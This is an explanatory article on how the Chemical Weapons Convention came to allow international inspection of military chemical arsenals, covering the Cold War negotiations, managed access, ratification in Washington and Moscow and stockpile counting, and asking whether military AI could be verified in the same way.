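# Inspecting military chemical arsenals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and whether military AI could be inspected the same way

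## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention ban, and why is it cited in debates about military AI?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold while international inspectors watch. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. NTI, an American non-profit that tracks arms control agreements, counts 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified the treaty, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the Convention. Eight members, including the United States and Russia, declared stockpiles, and in July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed that the last of the declared weapons had been destroyed.

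Chemical weapons injure people by poisoning them, while ordinary munitions rely on blast and metal fragments. Twentieth-century arsenals held mostly nerve agents and blister agents. Nerve agents such as sarin and VX disable an enzyme the body needs to switch off nerve signals to muscles, and a victim can stop breathing within minutes. Blister agents, of which sulfur mustard is the best known, burn the skin, eyes and lungs. Armies loaded some of these agents into shells, bombs, rockets and spray tanks, ready for use, and stored the rest in bulk in steel containers.

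The legal definition is wider. The official text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them), munitions specifically designed to release those chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. Each counts on its own, so an empty shell built for sarin is a chemical weapon. An ordinary howitzer that could fire the shell doesn't count, because the definition leaves out general-purpose weapons. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that artillery and aircraft capable of delivering chemical weapons fall outside the definition, and that members need not destroy them. This meant armies could give up chemical weapons and keep nearly everything else they owned.

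### The prohibitions

Article I sets out the basic duties. Members agree "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations to use them, or to help anyone else do these things. They also agree to destroy the chemical weapons they own, the plants that produced them, and any chemical weapons they abandoned on another member's territory.

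The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was much looser than the Convention. It prohibited the use of poison gas in war but let states build and keep arsenals, and several governments joined it while reserving the right to retaliate in kind. According to the U.S. government, the Protocol amounted to a ban on first use for the United States. The Convention forbids its members to use chemical weapons even against an enemy that has already used them. It also forbids their use in civil wars, which the Protocol did not cover.

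### The general purpose criterion and the Schedules

A ban on a fixed list of substances would have been easy to evade, since a chemist could make something that was not on it. The negotiators therefore defined the weapon by its purpose. Under what specialists call the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are:

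- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses;
- protection against toxic chemicals, such as the testing of gas masks;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

Chlorine shows how the rule works. Waterworks buy it by the tonne to disinfect drinking water, and it appears on none of the treaty's lists. But it counts as a chemical weapon if it is in a bomb or if an artillery unit keeps it for filling bombs. Inspectors cannot observe intent, but they can measure how much chlorine a site stores and ask how much water there is to treat. The treaty similarly allows police to use tear gas on rioters but bans soldiers from using it as a method of warfare.

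The Convention has three lists of chemicals, called Schedules, which determine what members must report and open to regular inspection. The ban also covers chemicals that are not on these lists. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history as weapons and few other uses, such as sarin, VX and sulfur mustard. A member may have no more than one tonne of these in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry uses in modest amounts. One is thiodiglycol, a precursor of sulfur mustard that is also used in ballpoint pen ink. *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) gives the ink as an example of chemistry with both civilian and military uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used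 to make plastics.

A 2018 case shows why the ban had to cover more than the listed chemicals. In March of that year, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not then on any Schedule. The convention's members later added these agents to Schedule 1, effective 7 June 2020. Until then, a laboratory could make small research samples without reporting them under the Schedule 1 rules, but making or using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal.

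### The OPCW and its inspections

Each member has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's highest body. The Conference sets the budget, appoints the Director-General and elects the Executive Council. It tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If that fails, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority of members present and voting can decide.

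The Executive Council handles business between sessions of the Conference. Its 41 members serve two-year terms and come from fixed regional groups, and 16 of the seats normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Substantive decisions need two-thirds of the whole Council, or 28 votes, and no state has a veto.

The inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff, which is led by the Director-General and may not take instructions from any government. If they count fewer shells at a depot than the state declared, the Secretariat raises the discrepancy with that state. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Secretariat must inform the Executive Council, which consults the state and can ask it to correct the problem by a set date. The Council can also alert all members and recommend measures to the Conference, which can restrict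 a member's rights under the treaty. In grave and urgent cases, the Council goes directly to the United Nations General Assembly and the Security Council, where, unlike in the OPCW, five states have a veto.

Inspectors carry out three kinds of mission. In a routine inspection, they visit a military or industrial site that a member state has declared, to check the declaration or watch the destruction of weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). In a challenge inspection, they go at short notice to any site in a member state, declared or not, at another member's request. They can also investigate reported uses of chemical weapons on the spot, taking samples and interviewing witnesses.

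### One rule for all members, armed forces included

These duties apply equally to every member, and the treaty does not exempt armed forces. A member is responsible for the chemical weapons it owns and for any in places under its jurisdiction or control. The U.S. government reads this to include a member's military bases abroad and territory it occupies. Like a paint factory, a military may hold toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes and in amounts that fit those purposes.

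The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, was instead an attempt to freeze the number of nuclear-armed states at the five that then existed: China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States (Global Governance Forum, 2024). The treaty obliges the five to pursue disarmament but sets no deadline, and all five still have nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire any.

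Inspection follows the same division. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check these declarations with measurements and surveillance. Most of this material is fuel for power stations and research reactors. The five nuclear-armed members admit the IAEA to civil plants they choose to offer, but its inspectors do not count their warheads. The chemical treaty, unlike the nuclear one, sent international inspectors to the great powers' arsenals.

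### The argument about military AI

AI governance researchers often cite the Convention, partly because few other agreements outside the nuclear field require verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen international nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in other fields since the Second World War: the Convention and the now abandoned Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

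Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres. Would-be inspectors care about it because chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms.

Military AI is harder to define. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, include every system that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, count all AI as civilian except what is built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A general-purpose model that a company trains and an army then runs on a classified network is military under the first definition but civilian under the second. Inspection requires the first, because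 checking what the army does with the model means going where the army runs it. Military AI here therefore means AI systems that armed forces develop, operate or use, from targeting software to large general-purpose models on classified networks.

The argument for leaving such systems out of an international agreement has two premises and a conclusion:

1. States will not open their military programmes to international inspectors.
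2. An agreement that covered military AI could not work without such inspectors.
3. An AI agreement must therefore leave military AI out.

The claim that states will refuse inspection has a serious basis. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, points out that the openness that would calm a rival's fears can also show the rival where a state's own forces are weak. The claim that inspectors are necessary also has support. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) finds that states cannot reliably learn from outside what another state is computing, and that checking it will take that state's cooperation. This does not quite prove that inspectors are necessary, since some of that cooperation could involve monitoring devices instead of people. Somebody would still have to install the devices and make sure that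 nobody had tampered with them.

Much existing regulation already treats civilian and military AI separately. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems placed on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions across the jurisdictions it studied. Governments discuss military AI in separate forums, including the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain and, since a resolution of December 2024, the UN General Assembly, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2025). Not everyone who separates the two believes that military inspection is impossible. Trager and colleagues would regulate civilian AI first because arms control is slow and often fails, but they want work on military AI to continue in parallel.

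If an agreement exempts military AI, however, a government could sign it and then build the forbidden system at a military base. This fear comes up in a 2026 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group. If rivals expect this of each other, even a strict agreement on civilian AI will not reassure them much.

The Convention is cited in debates about military AI because it appears to refute the premise that states will not open military programmes to inspectors. People who cite it may be making either of two claims, which need different evidence. The weak claim is that states have let international inspectors into a military programme at least once, and the strong claim is that they could do so for military AI.

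Rival states have opened weapons sites to inspectors before, so it is wrong to say that they never would. The Convention is not the only example. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). Those inspectors worked for the rival government, whereas the OPCW's inspectors work for an organisation to which nearly every state belongs. This makes the Convention the closer precedent for a global agreement.

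The strong claim does not follow from the weak one. States with chemical weapons let inspectors into programmes they had agreed to abolish, whereas armed forces would presumably keep using AI under most agreements. The Convention provides for access to other military sites through challenge inspections, but none had taken place by the time *Verifying International Agreements on AI* was published in 2025.

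Several proposals nevertheless build on the chemical model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) models compute monitoring on the OPCW's combination of declarations, Schedules and inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) borrows the challenge inspection for a draft treaty, but gives the United States and China a veto that no OPCW member has.

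Critics reply that the technologies differ too much. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that civilian and military chemicals are at least partly separable, while civilian and military AI are the same technology in different settings, so no one could verify a limit on military AI alone. This objection to restricting military AI also counts against exempting it, because if the technology is the same, an agreement that covers only civilian sites leaves the same work unchecked at military ones.

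Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who want a new AI inspectorate modelled partly on the OPCW, concede that sarin has no civilian use while the same chip cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Sarin is the wrong comparison, since the Convention also covers chlorine and phosgene, which have many civilian uses. But an inspector can infer a good deal about a chemical's purpose from its type and quantity, and much less about what a chip cluster is being used for from its size.

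How well inspection would work may also depend on the kind of military AI. Harack and colleagues judge that, with a few years of serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, even for sensitive uses. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons after five years of such effort, because the political obstacles are severe. A model in a military data centre may therefore be a better candidate for inspection than the software in a drone.

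## How did Washington and Moscow come to accept inspectors at their chemical weapons sites?

For most of the Cold War, the United States demanded on-site inspection of chemical weapons and the Soviet Union refused it. In August 1987, Moscow agreed to nearly everything Washington had asked for. American officials then had to consider what inspectors might see at their own bases, and by 1991 the United States was asking for less. The Convention's inspection rules resulted from both changes of position.

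### The long refusal

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 made no provision for inspection, so no outside body had the right to investigate reported gas attacks on the ground. Italy, a member since 1928, used mustard gas in Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) in 1935 and 1936. It first denied this and then called the attacks a lawful reprisal. Japan reportedly used several gases in China from 1937, according to UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide written during the talks on a ban.

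West Germany accepted inspectors long before any other country. In 1954, as a condition of joining the Western European Union and later NATO, it promised not to make chemical weapons on its territory, and the Union's arms control agency made on-site checks from 1956. Unlike the superpowers, West Germany was a defeated country seeking international acceptance, and it had no chemical arsenal to show.

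Talks on a global ban began in Geneva at the end of the 1960s, in the forum that became the Conference on Disarmament. Britain and the United States wanted to ban biological weapons first. They argued that biological weapons had so little military value that a treaty could do without strict checks, whereas a chemical ban would need the on-site inspections that the Soviet bloc rejected. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. UNIDIR is sceptical of the official reasoning, because armies thought chemical weapons useful and were reluctant to give them up. An American document supports this doubt. In the mid-1970s, National Security Council staff objected to a Soviet draft because it relied on each side's own intelligence for verification, but also because it would require the destruction of existing lethal stocks.

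Soviet negotiators wanted each state to police itself, with satellites and other national technical means as a further check. They regarded foreign inspection as licensed spying. Western governments replied that a nerve agent plant looks much like any other chemical plant from above, and that only the two superpowers had good satellites, so other countries would have to trust the superpowers' account of the images. In bilateral talks between 1976 and 1980, Washington and Moscow agreed that inspections could take place on request, but Moscow took this to mean that the inspected state could refuse.

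The refusal weakened in stages, starting before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The first step in the table is from UNIDIR, and the others are from Burck (1987), in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Interest Report*.

| Date | What the Soviet Union accepted |
|---|---|
| June 1982 | Regular inspection of the destruction of stockpiles, and of one small plant making highly toxic chemicals for permitted purposes |
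| February 1984 | Inspectors continuously present while weapons are destroyed |
| January 1986 | Inspection of the elimination of production plants |
| November 1986 | Inspection of the civilian chemical industry |
| February 1987 | Immediate declaration of all stocks and their locations, checked on site |
| August 1987 | Challenge inspection at short notice, with no right of refusal |

The first five steps mostly concerned sites that a government would list itself. A state that wanted to cheat would leave a depot off its list, and only the last step dealt with unlisted sites.

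### The American draft of 1984

On 18 April 1984, Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva. He told the delegates that watching a state destroy its declared weapons would not prove that it had declared them all. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984) records his solution, an "open invitation" under which every member would let international inspectors into all its military, government-owned and government-controlled facilities at short notice.

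Under Article X of the draft, a member would have 48 hours' warning of an inspection and no right to refuse it. A panel of five states, including both superpowers, would have to start each inspection. Under Article XI, which covered all other sites, the inspected state could refuse. The American drafters had in mind the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects private owners more than government departments.

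This division suited the United States much better than the Soviet Union. Inspectors could have entered any Soviet chemical plant, because the state owned its industry, but they might have been kept out of privately owned American plants. In 1986 Washington extended Article X to private plants that supplied the government. Soviet negotiators still wanted it to cover every private plant, including those American companies owned abroad.

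Moscow at first responded coolly to the U.S. plan. The state news agency Tass complained that the plan overemphasized verification and played down the need to scrap the weapons, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. plan magnifies checks — Tass*. A 1984 Soviet pamphlet, now in the Marxists Internet Archive, accused Washington of writing the draft to make progress impossible.

Some Americans suspected the same. Burck writes that certain administration officials, whom he does not name, championed the inspection demands because they were sure the Soviets would reject them. The demand also seems to have grown as it moved up through the government. An undated paper by an interagency working group, in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* folder, recommended a milder version in which states could refuse inspection anywhere except at declared storage and production sites. The only consequence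 of refusing would be a report to the other members and the UN Security Council. The president's final decision removed this option for government sites.

The best evidence that Ronald Reagan meant his proposal for "anywhere-anytime" inspection seriously is a secret White House directive of April 1984, *US Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons*. In it, he explained that such inspections would increase a violator's risk of exposure. He also ordered officials to work out how to protect sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons from inspectors arriving at short notice. Because the directive was secret, he had no audience to impress, and he would have had little need for such a plan if he had been certain the Soviets would refuse.

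The same directive ordered a public campaign for the treaty and for new American chemical weapons, which Congress had repeatedly declined to fund. A generous offer that Moscow rejected would have helped the case for those weapons. Reagan may well have been sincere about his stated purpose while some of his officials were counting on a refusal. The agencies were divided. In January 1984 the press had reported that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was surprised to hear Secretary of State George Shultz announce that a draft treaty was coming.

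For two years the sceptics seemed right. In July 1984 the American negotiator, Louis Fields, said that a treaty might be further away than six months earlier, The Press reported in *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* (1984). American sources suspected that Moscow did not want to give Reagan a success in an election year. In June 1986 Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official who followed the talks, saw "not much prospect for progress", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say*. The obstacle was still short-notice inspection of suspected sites. That summer Britain proposed a compromise under which a state could keep inspectors out of a place in exceptional cases, but would then have to settle the suspicion some other way.

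### Moscow says yes

On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Conference on Disarmament that his government would accept mandatory challenge inspections. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending, and Soviet secrecy hindered both. His negotiators were making similar concessions in the talks on intermediate-range missiles.

Nikita Smidovich of the Soviet delegation explained the new position at a conference in Canada that October. A member state could request an inspection of any facility or location. Inspectors would arrive within 48 hours, and no state could refuse them. The inspected state could propose an alternative to full access, but the requesting state would decide whether it was good enough. The position went further than the American draft in one respect, because it made no exception for private property.

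Burck writes that the concession caused intense debate in the American military and intelligence communities, where people worried that a rival could use a real or invented suspicion about nerve gas to see advanced weapons or intelligence sites. Fear of retaliation in kind might discourage frivolous requests, but a serious request could still lead inspectors past something secret. Reagan had asked in 1984 for a plan to deal with this problem, but well into Bush's presidency, which began in 1989, the administration still had no detailed position on how challenge inspections should work.

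### Shikhany, Tooele and Wyoming

The two sides began by showing each other weapons. On 3 and 4 October 1987 the Soviet Union took foreign delegations to Shikhany, its main chemical warfare centre, on the Volga. Each of the 40 countries in the Geneva talks could send three people, and five other countries received invitations, according to Stars and Stripes (1987). The visitors saw a display of munitions on the first day and watched the Soviets destroy a chemical weapon on the second.

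Papers Past's *Display of Soviet chemical weapons*, a contemporary newspaper report, counts 110 visitors and 19 types of munition. Some of the Western military visitors doubted that these were all the types the Soviet Union had. They could not check, because the hosts had chosen the place and the exhibits. The same report put the Soviet arsenal at 510,000 to 612,000 tonnes. In December Moscow announced that it held no more than 50,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Part of the gap may arise because one figure covers whole munitions and the other only the agent inside them, but a gap this large shows why inspectors needed to check a government's own figure.

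A Soviet group made the return visit on 19 and 20 November, touring the US Army's chemical weapons facilities at Tooele, Utah. The programme included a storage bunker and the procedures for destroying old weapons. The Los Angeles Times noted in *Soviets to Visit U.S. Chemical Arms Bases* that Soviet experts had turned down an invitation to the same place in 1983. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Arms experts at odds over pact*, the visitors said during the tour that a treaty was near, but the chief American negotiator, Max Friedersdorf, called this "overly optimistic".

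Despite the visits, the United States began producing binary weapons on 16 December, its first chemical weapons since 1969. These shells carry two less toxic chemicals in separate compartments and mix them in flight to form nerve agent. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile* that the Soviet foreign ministry expressed shock, because Reagan and Gorbachev had promised at a summit days earlier to negotiate a ban. Washington argued that it needed a modern deterrent until a treaty took effect.

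On 23 September 1989, Shevardnadze and the American secretary of state, James Baker, signed a memorandum at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, under which their governments would exchange data on their chemical weapons and test inspections on each other. Washington had proposed the idea, and the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996) describes it as a verification experiment meant to advance the global treaty. In the first phase, the two governments would exchange general data by the end of 1989 and let each other's experts visit stockpiles and plants by the following June, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bush, Gorbachev to Hold Arms Summit*. In the second, which was delayed until 1994, inspectors would check more detailed data on site and carry out a few trial challenge inspections.

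A draft of the American submission, *Phase I Data Pertaining to the Memorandum of Understanding*, lists sarin, VX, mustard, lewisite (another blister agent) and the components of binary weapons. Its cover was marked secret but noted that officials could release it to the USSR, so the American government was ready to give its main adversary information about its arsenal that it still kept from its own public.

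On 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev went further and signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks without waiting for the other members of the Geneva conference. Each side would begin destruction by the end of 1992 and reduce its stock to 5,000 tonnes of agent by the end of 2002. *Superpowers to destroy chemical weapons*, a History.com article, puts the planned cut at 80 per cent. Inspectors from each country would watch the other's weapons being destroyed.

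The agreement never entered into force. The two governments did not finish the inspection procedures it required, and Russia, which inherited the Soviet arsenal in 1991, could not pay for destruction on the agreed schedule. In 1996 the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, told Washington that the agreement had outlived its usefulness. Years of visits and data exchanges had made both arsenals less secret, but the two countries still needed the global treaty to put them under binding inspection.

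### Practice inspections and the American retreat

From the late 1980s, while diplomats argued over the principle of challenge inspection, British officials staged practice inspections, first at military sites and later at other government establishments. One team played the inspectors and the site's staff played the hosts. The exercises tested whether inspectors could settle a suspicion about chemical weapons without learning the site's other secrets. Britain reported the results to the Geneva conference.

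Suppose inspectors suspect that a bunker holds nerve agent shells, when it really holds a new missile. Full access would let them settle the question, but they would also learn what the missile looks like. If the host refused entry, the missile would stay secret, but the inspectors couldn't rule out shells. The British trials explored ways to give inspectors partial access. A host could cover the missile with a sheet and let the inspectors see that its outline didn't match a chemical shell's. If there were forty such bunkers, the inspectors could pick a few at random to check.

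This approach became known as managed access. Masahiko Asada's chapter in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) explains that the Convention's annex on verification lists several of the methods. Hosts may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and displays, log off computers and offer random access to a selection of places. In return, they must make every reasonable effort to show that anything they hide is unrelated to the suspicion.

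Britain continued the exercises after the treaty was signed. John Walker of the Foreign Office presented their lessons at a 2002 workshop, as recorded in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002). The main lesson was that a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if the staff have prepared it carefully. Hosts who did not know an answer did better to find it than to guess, and those who were too helpful made inspectors suspect they were being led away from something. Inspectors learned to follow paper trails and look for anomalies, since they were unlikely to find a filled shell on a short visit.

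The trials were easier than real inspections would be. Tucker, who lists the United States among the other countries that held them, notes that the teams had only about ten members, whereas a large military base might need many more. Also, a British official playing an inspector at a British base is not trying to steal its secrets, so a successful exercise shows that hosts and inspectors can resolve a suspicion but is weaker evidence about what a hostile intelligence officer would learn.

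The American defence and intelligence agencies remained more cautious than the British. In July 1991 the United States, joined by Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed a new text on challenge inspections to replace the 1984 formula. Under this text, the inspected state could negotiate the boundary of the site and what inspectors would see inside it, and could take longer to let them in. Washington kept the principle that any site could be inspected but gave up its demand for immediate and complete access.

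The rest of the American design survived. GAO's *Arms Control*, a September 1991 report by the investigative arm of Congress, still described the draft convention as based on the American proposal of 1984. Opponents of the treaty saw the retreat as a serious loss. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper from a conservative Washington think tank, calls it a unilateral concession made to speed up the talks. But the dropped demand would have applied to American bases too, and American agencies had come to see it as a danger.

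### The last stockpile and the other states

The United States had also wanted to keep some of its weapons for longer than the treaty would allow. In 1989 Bush had offered to destroy all but about 2 per cent of the American stockpile, and to keep the remainder until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Washington also claimed a right to retaliate with chemical weapons if an enemy used them first. Many countries without such weapons saw this as the beginning of a second Non-Proliferation Treaty, with one rule for countries that had the weapons and another for everyone else.

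On 13 May 1991, a few weeks after the Gulf War, Bush gave up both claims. Once the Convention was in force, the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation, and it would destroy its whole stock within ten years. It had just defeated Iraq, which had a large chemical arsenal, without using chemical weapons. The decision removed the most obvious inequality from the draft and made it harder for others to insist on exceptions.

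In 1987 France argued that countries with small stocks of chemical weapons should be free to keep them, and even add to them, until the superpowers had reduced theirs to a similar level. No other government supported the proposal, and France dropped it in 1988. Several Arab states objected that they should not have to give up chemical weapons while Israel had nuclear ones, and Egypt has never joined the Convention.

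China and some developing countries disliked the very idea of challenge inspections. They feared that powerful states would use them to spy on or harass weaker ones, and China wanted the Executive Council to approve each request before inspectors set out. The American retreat of 1991 did not meet this objection, because it gave the inspected state more control once inspectors arrived but still left the accusing state free to start an inspection. China also wanted Japan to be responsible for clearing up the chemical weapons its army had abandoned in China during the Second World War. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Kamal (1989), writing as Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, complained more generally that the negotiators were not giving full weight to developing countries' concerns. One of these was access to chemical technology, which a group of Western exporters led by Australia had begun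 to restrict.

Australia circulated a complete compromise text in March 1992, and the German chairman of the negotiations, Adolf von Wagner, then produced his own and allowed few changes to it. As a compromise on challenge inspections, his text let them go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council voted to stop a request as abusive, and it gave the inspected state the protections of managed access. China won a requirement that states destroy weapons they had abandoned abroad. The trade provisions promised developing countries a review of export restrictions but did not abolish them.

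Russia's problem was the deadline for destroying its stockpile. In Thakur and Haru's book, Robert Mathews, an Australian scientist who helped draft the treaty, recalls Russian negotiators making it clear in 1992 that they would struggle to finish within ten years without a great deal of foreign help. The final text kept the deadline but allowed extensions. The conference completed the draft on 3 September 1992, and 130 states signed it in Paris the following January.

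### Ratification in Washington and Moscow

Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger signed the Convention for the United States in the last days of Bush's presidency. Bill Clinton then needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which took more than four years to win. His administration withdrew the treaty from a planned vote in September 1996, after the Republican presidential candidate, Bob Dole, opposed it. That autumn Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, which set the date of entry into force at 29 April 1997. If the Senate had not acted by then, the United States would have had no seat on the first Executive Council and no Americans among the inspectors.

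Opponents, led by Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the treaty would disarm only the countries that obeyed it. Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea had not signed it, and opponents said that countries that joined and then cheated would be hard to catch. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* argues that inspectors could not find a violator determined to hide, because many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used in fertilisers and pesticides. Critics also feared that inspections would expose American companies' trade secrets, and warned that a clause on sharing protective equipment would help countries such as Iran. Weinberger, who as defence secretary had reportedly been surprised by the 1984 initiative, testified against ratification, as did two other former defence secretaries.

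The Heritage Foundation proposed instead to renegotiate the Convention on the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that the United States could keep a chemical stockpile as a deterrent and avoid intrusive inspection. China, India and Pakistan seem unlikely to have accepted this, since much smaller privileges had been an obstacle until 1991.

Supporters answered the charge of unilateral disarmament by pointing out that the United States was already destroying most of its chemical weapons under a law Congress had passed in the 1980s. Rejecting the treaty would release other countries from destroying their weapons without preserving the American arsenal. Inspections would also give American intelligence information it could not get by itself. The chemical industry, which would have to admit the inspectors, also supported the treaty. It had helped to shape the rules, and it feared losing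 up to $600 million a year in exports once members began to restrict trade with non-members.

The argument about cheating was mainly about how large a violation had to be before it mattered. One proposed condition would have barred ratification unless the president could certify that American agencies could detect militarily significant violations, and senators discussed a threshold of one tonne of chemical agent. By Burck's figures, an army needs about a tonne to attack one square kilometre, while the French government put the smallest stockpile of military value at around 1,000 tonnes. Inspectors had a fair chance of noticing an illegal arsenal of 1,000 tonnes, but nobody could promise that they would find a single tonne. Asada calls the proposed condition one of the "killer conditions", meaning that its purpose was to prevent ratification.

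The Senate removed five such conditions, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia. On 24 April 1997 it approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26, with 29 Republicans joining all 45 Democrats. It attached 28 other conditions, some of which limit what inspectors may do on American soil. The United States formally joined the next day, as did China.

The main objection in Moscow was cost. Russia had an economy in crisis and the largest chemical arsenal in the world, and members of parliament asked who would pay the billions of dollars needed to destroy it. Some also worried about the safety of people living near the depots. The government answered that the weapons were ageing and would have to be destroyed anyway, and that foreign money would be easier to get if Russia joined the treaty. If Russia stayed out, it would also have no say in the OPCW, which was already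 writing its working rules. The lower house approved the Convention on 31 October 1997 and the upper house a few days later. Russia became a member on 5 December, ten years after its officers had shown foreigners round Shikhany, and its depots then came under OPCW inspection.

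## How were the declared arsenals counted and destroyed under inspection?

The eight OPCW members that declared a chemical weapons stockpile, which the organisation calls possessor states, each told inspectors what they had and where. Inspectors worked from these declarations rather than searching for weapons. They checked each declaration against the weapons, then tracked the weapons until the state had destroyed them. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV* has the full rules, which form Part IV(A) of the Convention's Verification Annex.

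### The declaration and the freeze

A member had 30 days after joining to declare its chemical weapons. For each storage site, it gave the name, the geographical coordinates and a diagram showing the boundary and each bunker. It identified every chemical stored there by scientific name and structural formula. For each type of munition, it gave the calibre, the number of items and the nominal weight of chemical per item.

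The tonnage is the number of items multiplied by the weight of agent in each. For example, the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky held 51,740 M55 rockets filled with sarin, according to PEO ACWA's *Blue Grass Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026), a fact sheet from the office that ran the destruction plant. Each M55, an unguided artillery rocket, carried a little under five kilograms of agent, so these rockets held about 250 tonnes of sarin, more than half of all the agent at the depot.

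Binary weapons needed a special rule because they contain no nerve agent until they are in flight. A state had to declare the amount of agent the ingredients would yield if the reaction worked perfectly. Members also had to declare any chemical weapons they had sent abroad or received since 1946, if the amount exceeded one tonne per chemical per year, and name the other country. The OPCW could then compare the two governments' records.

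Even a cooperative government had to keep correcting its declaration. The United States amended its declaration six times in 2023, with the last amendment numbered 83 (OPCW, 2024). An amendment alone was therefore not a sign of cheating, and inspectors had to judge each one on its content.

The state had to stop moving chemical weapons out of its stores, except to destroy them, by the time it handed in its declaration. Without this freeze, a government could have explained any shortfall by saying the missing shells were at another base. The state could still guard the weapons, check them for leaks and do routine maintenance, but it could not replace the agent or the munition bodies. This stopped armies from renewing an ageing arsenal while they waited to destroy it.

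### Counting the weapons

Inspectors visited soon after a state submitted its declaration to check it. They could count everything in a store, everything in the buildings they picked, or every item of a type they picked. The host had to arrange the weapons so that inspectors could reach them. Inspectors could seal the bunkers during the count, so that they could tell if anyone had opened one. Without seals, the host could have hidden a shortage by moving shells from a bunker that had been counted to one that had not, so that the same shells were counted twice.

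Later visits checked that nothing had left without the inspectors' knowledge. The Technical Secretariat gave 48 hours' notice and had to choose sites so that the host could not predict the date. At Blue Grass, inspectors usually came once a year, and twice a year after destruction began, according to the U.S. Army's *BGCA treaty office keeps nation in compliance*. The April 2021 visit was the 25th, according to the Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success*.

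According to the Army's article, a team of about five people from different countries put on protective gear and counted the weapons in each igloo, or earth-covered bunker. They compared their count with the Army's inventory database and read the shipping papers for weapons that had gone to the destruction plant. Escorts from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), a Pentagon agency that handles treaty inspections, accompanied them throughout. The depot's staff had training in what they could discuss with the visitors.

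If, for example, the first inventory found 51,740 rockets and the shipping papers showed that 10,000 had since gone to the plant, 41,740 should remain in the igloos. The Army could not hide a shortage by inventing a shipment, because other OPCW inspectors had counted the rockets as they arrived at the plant.

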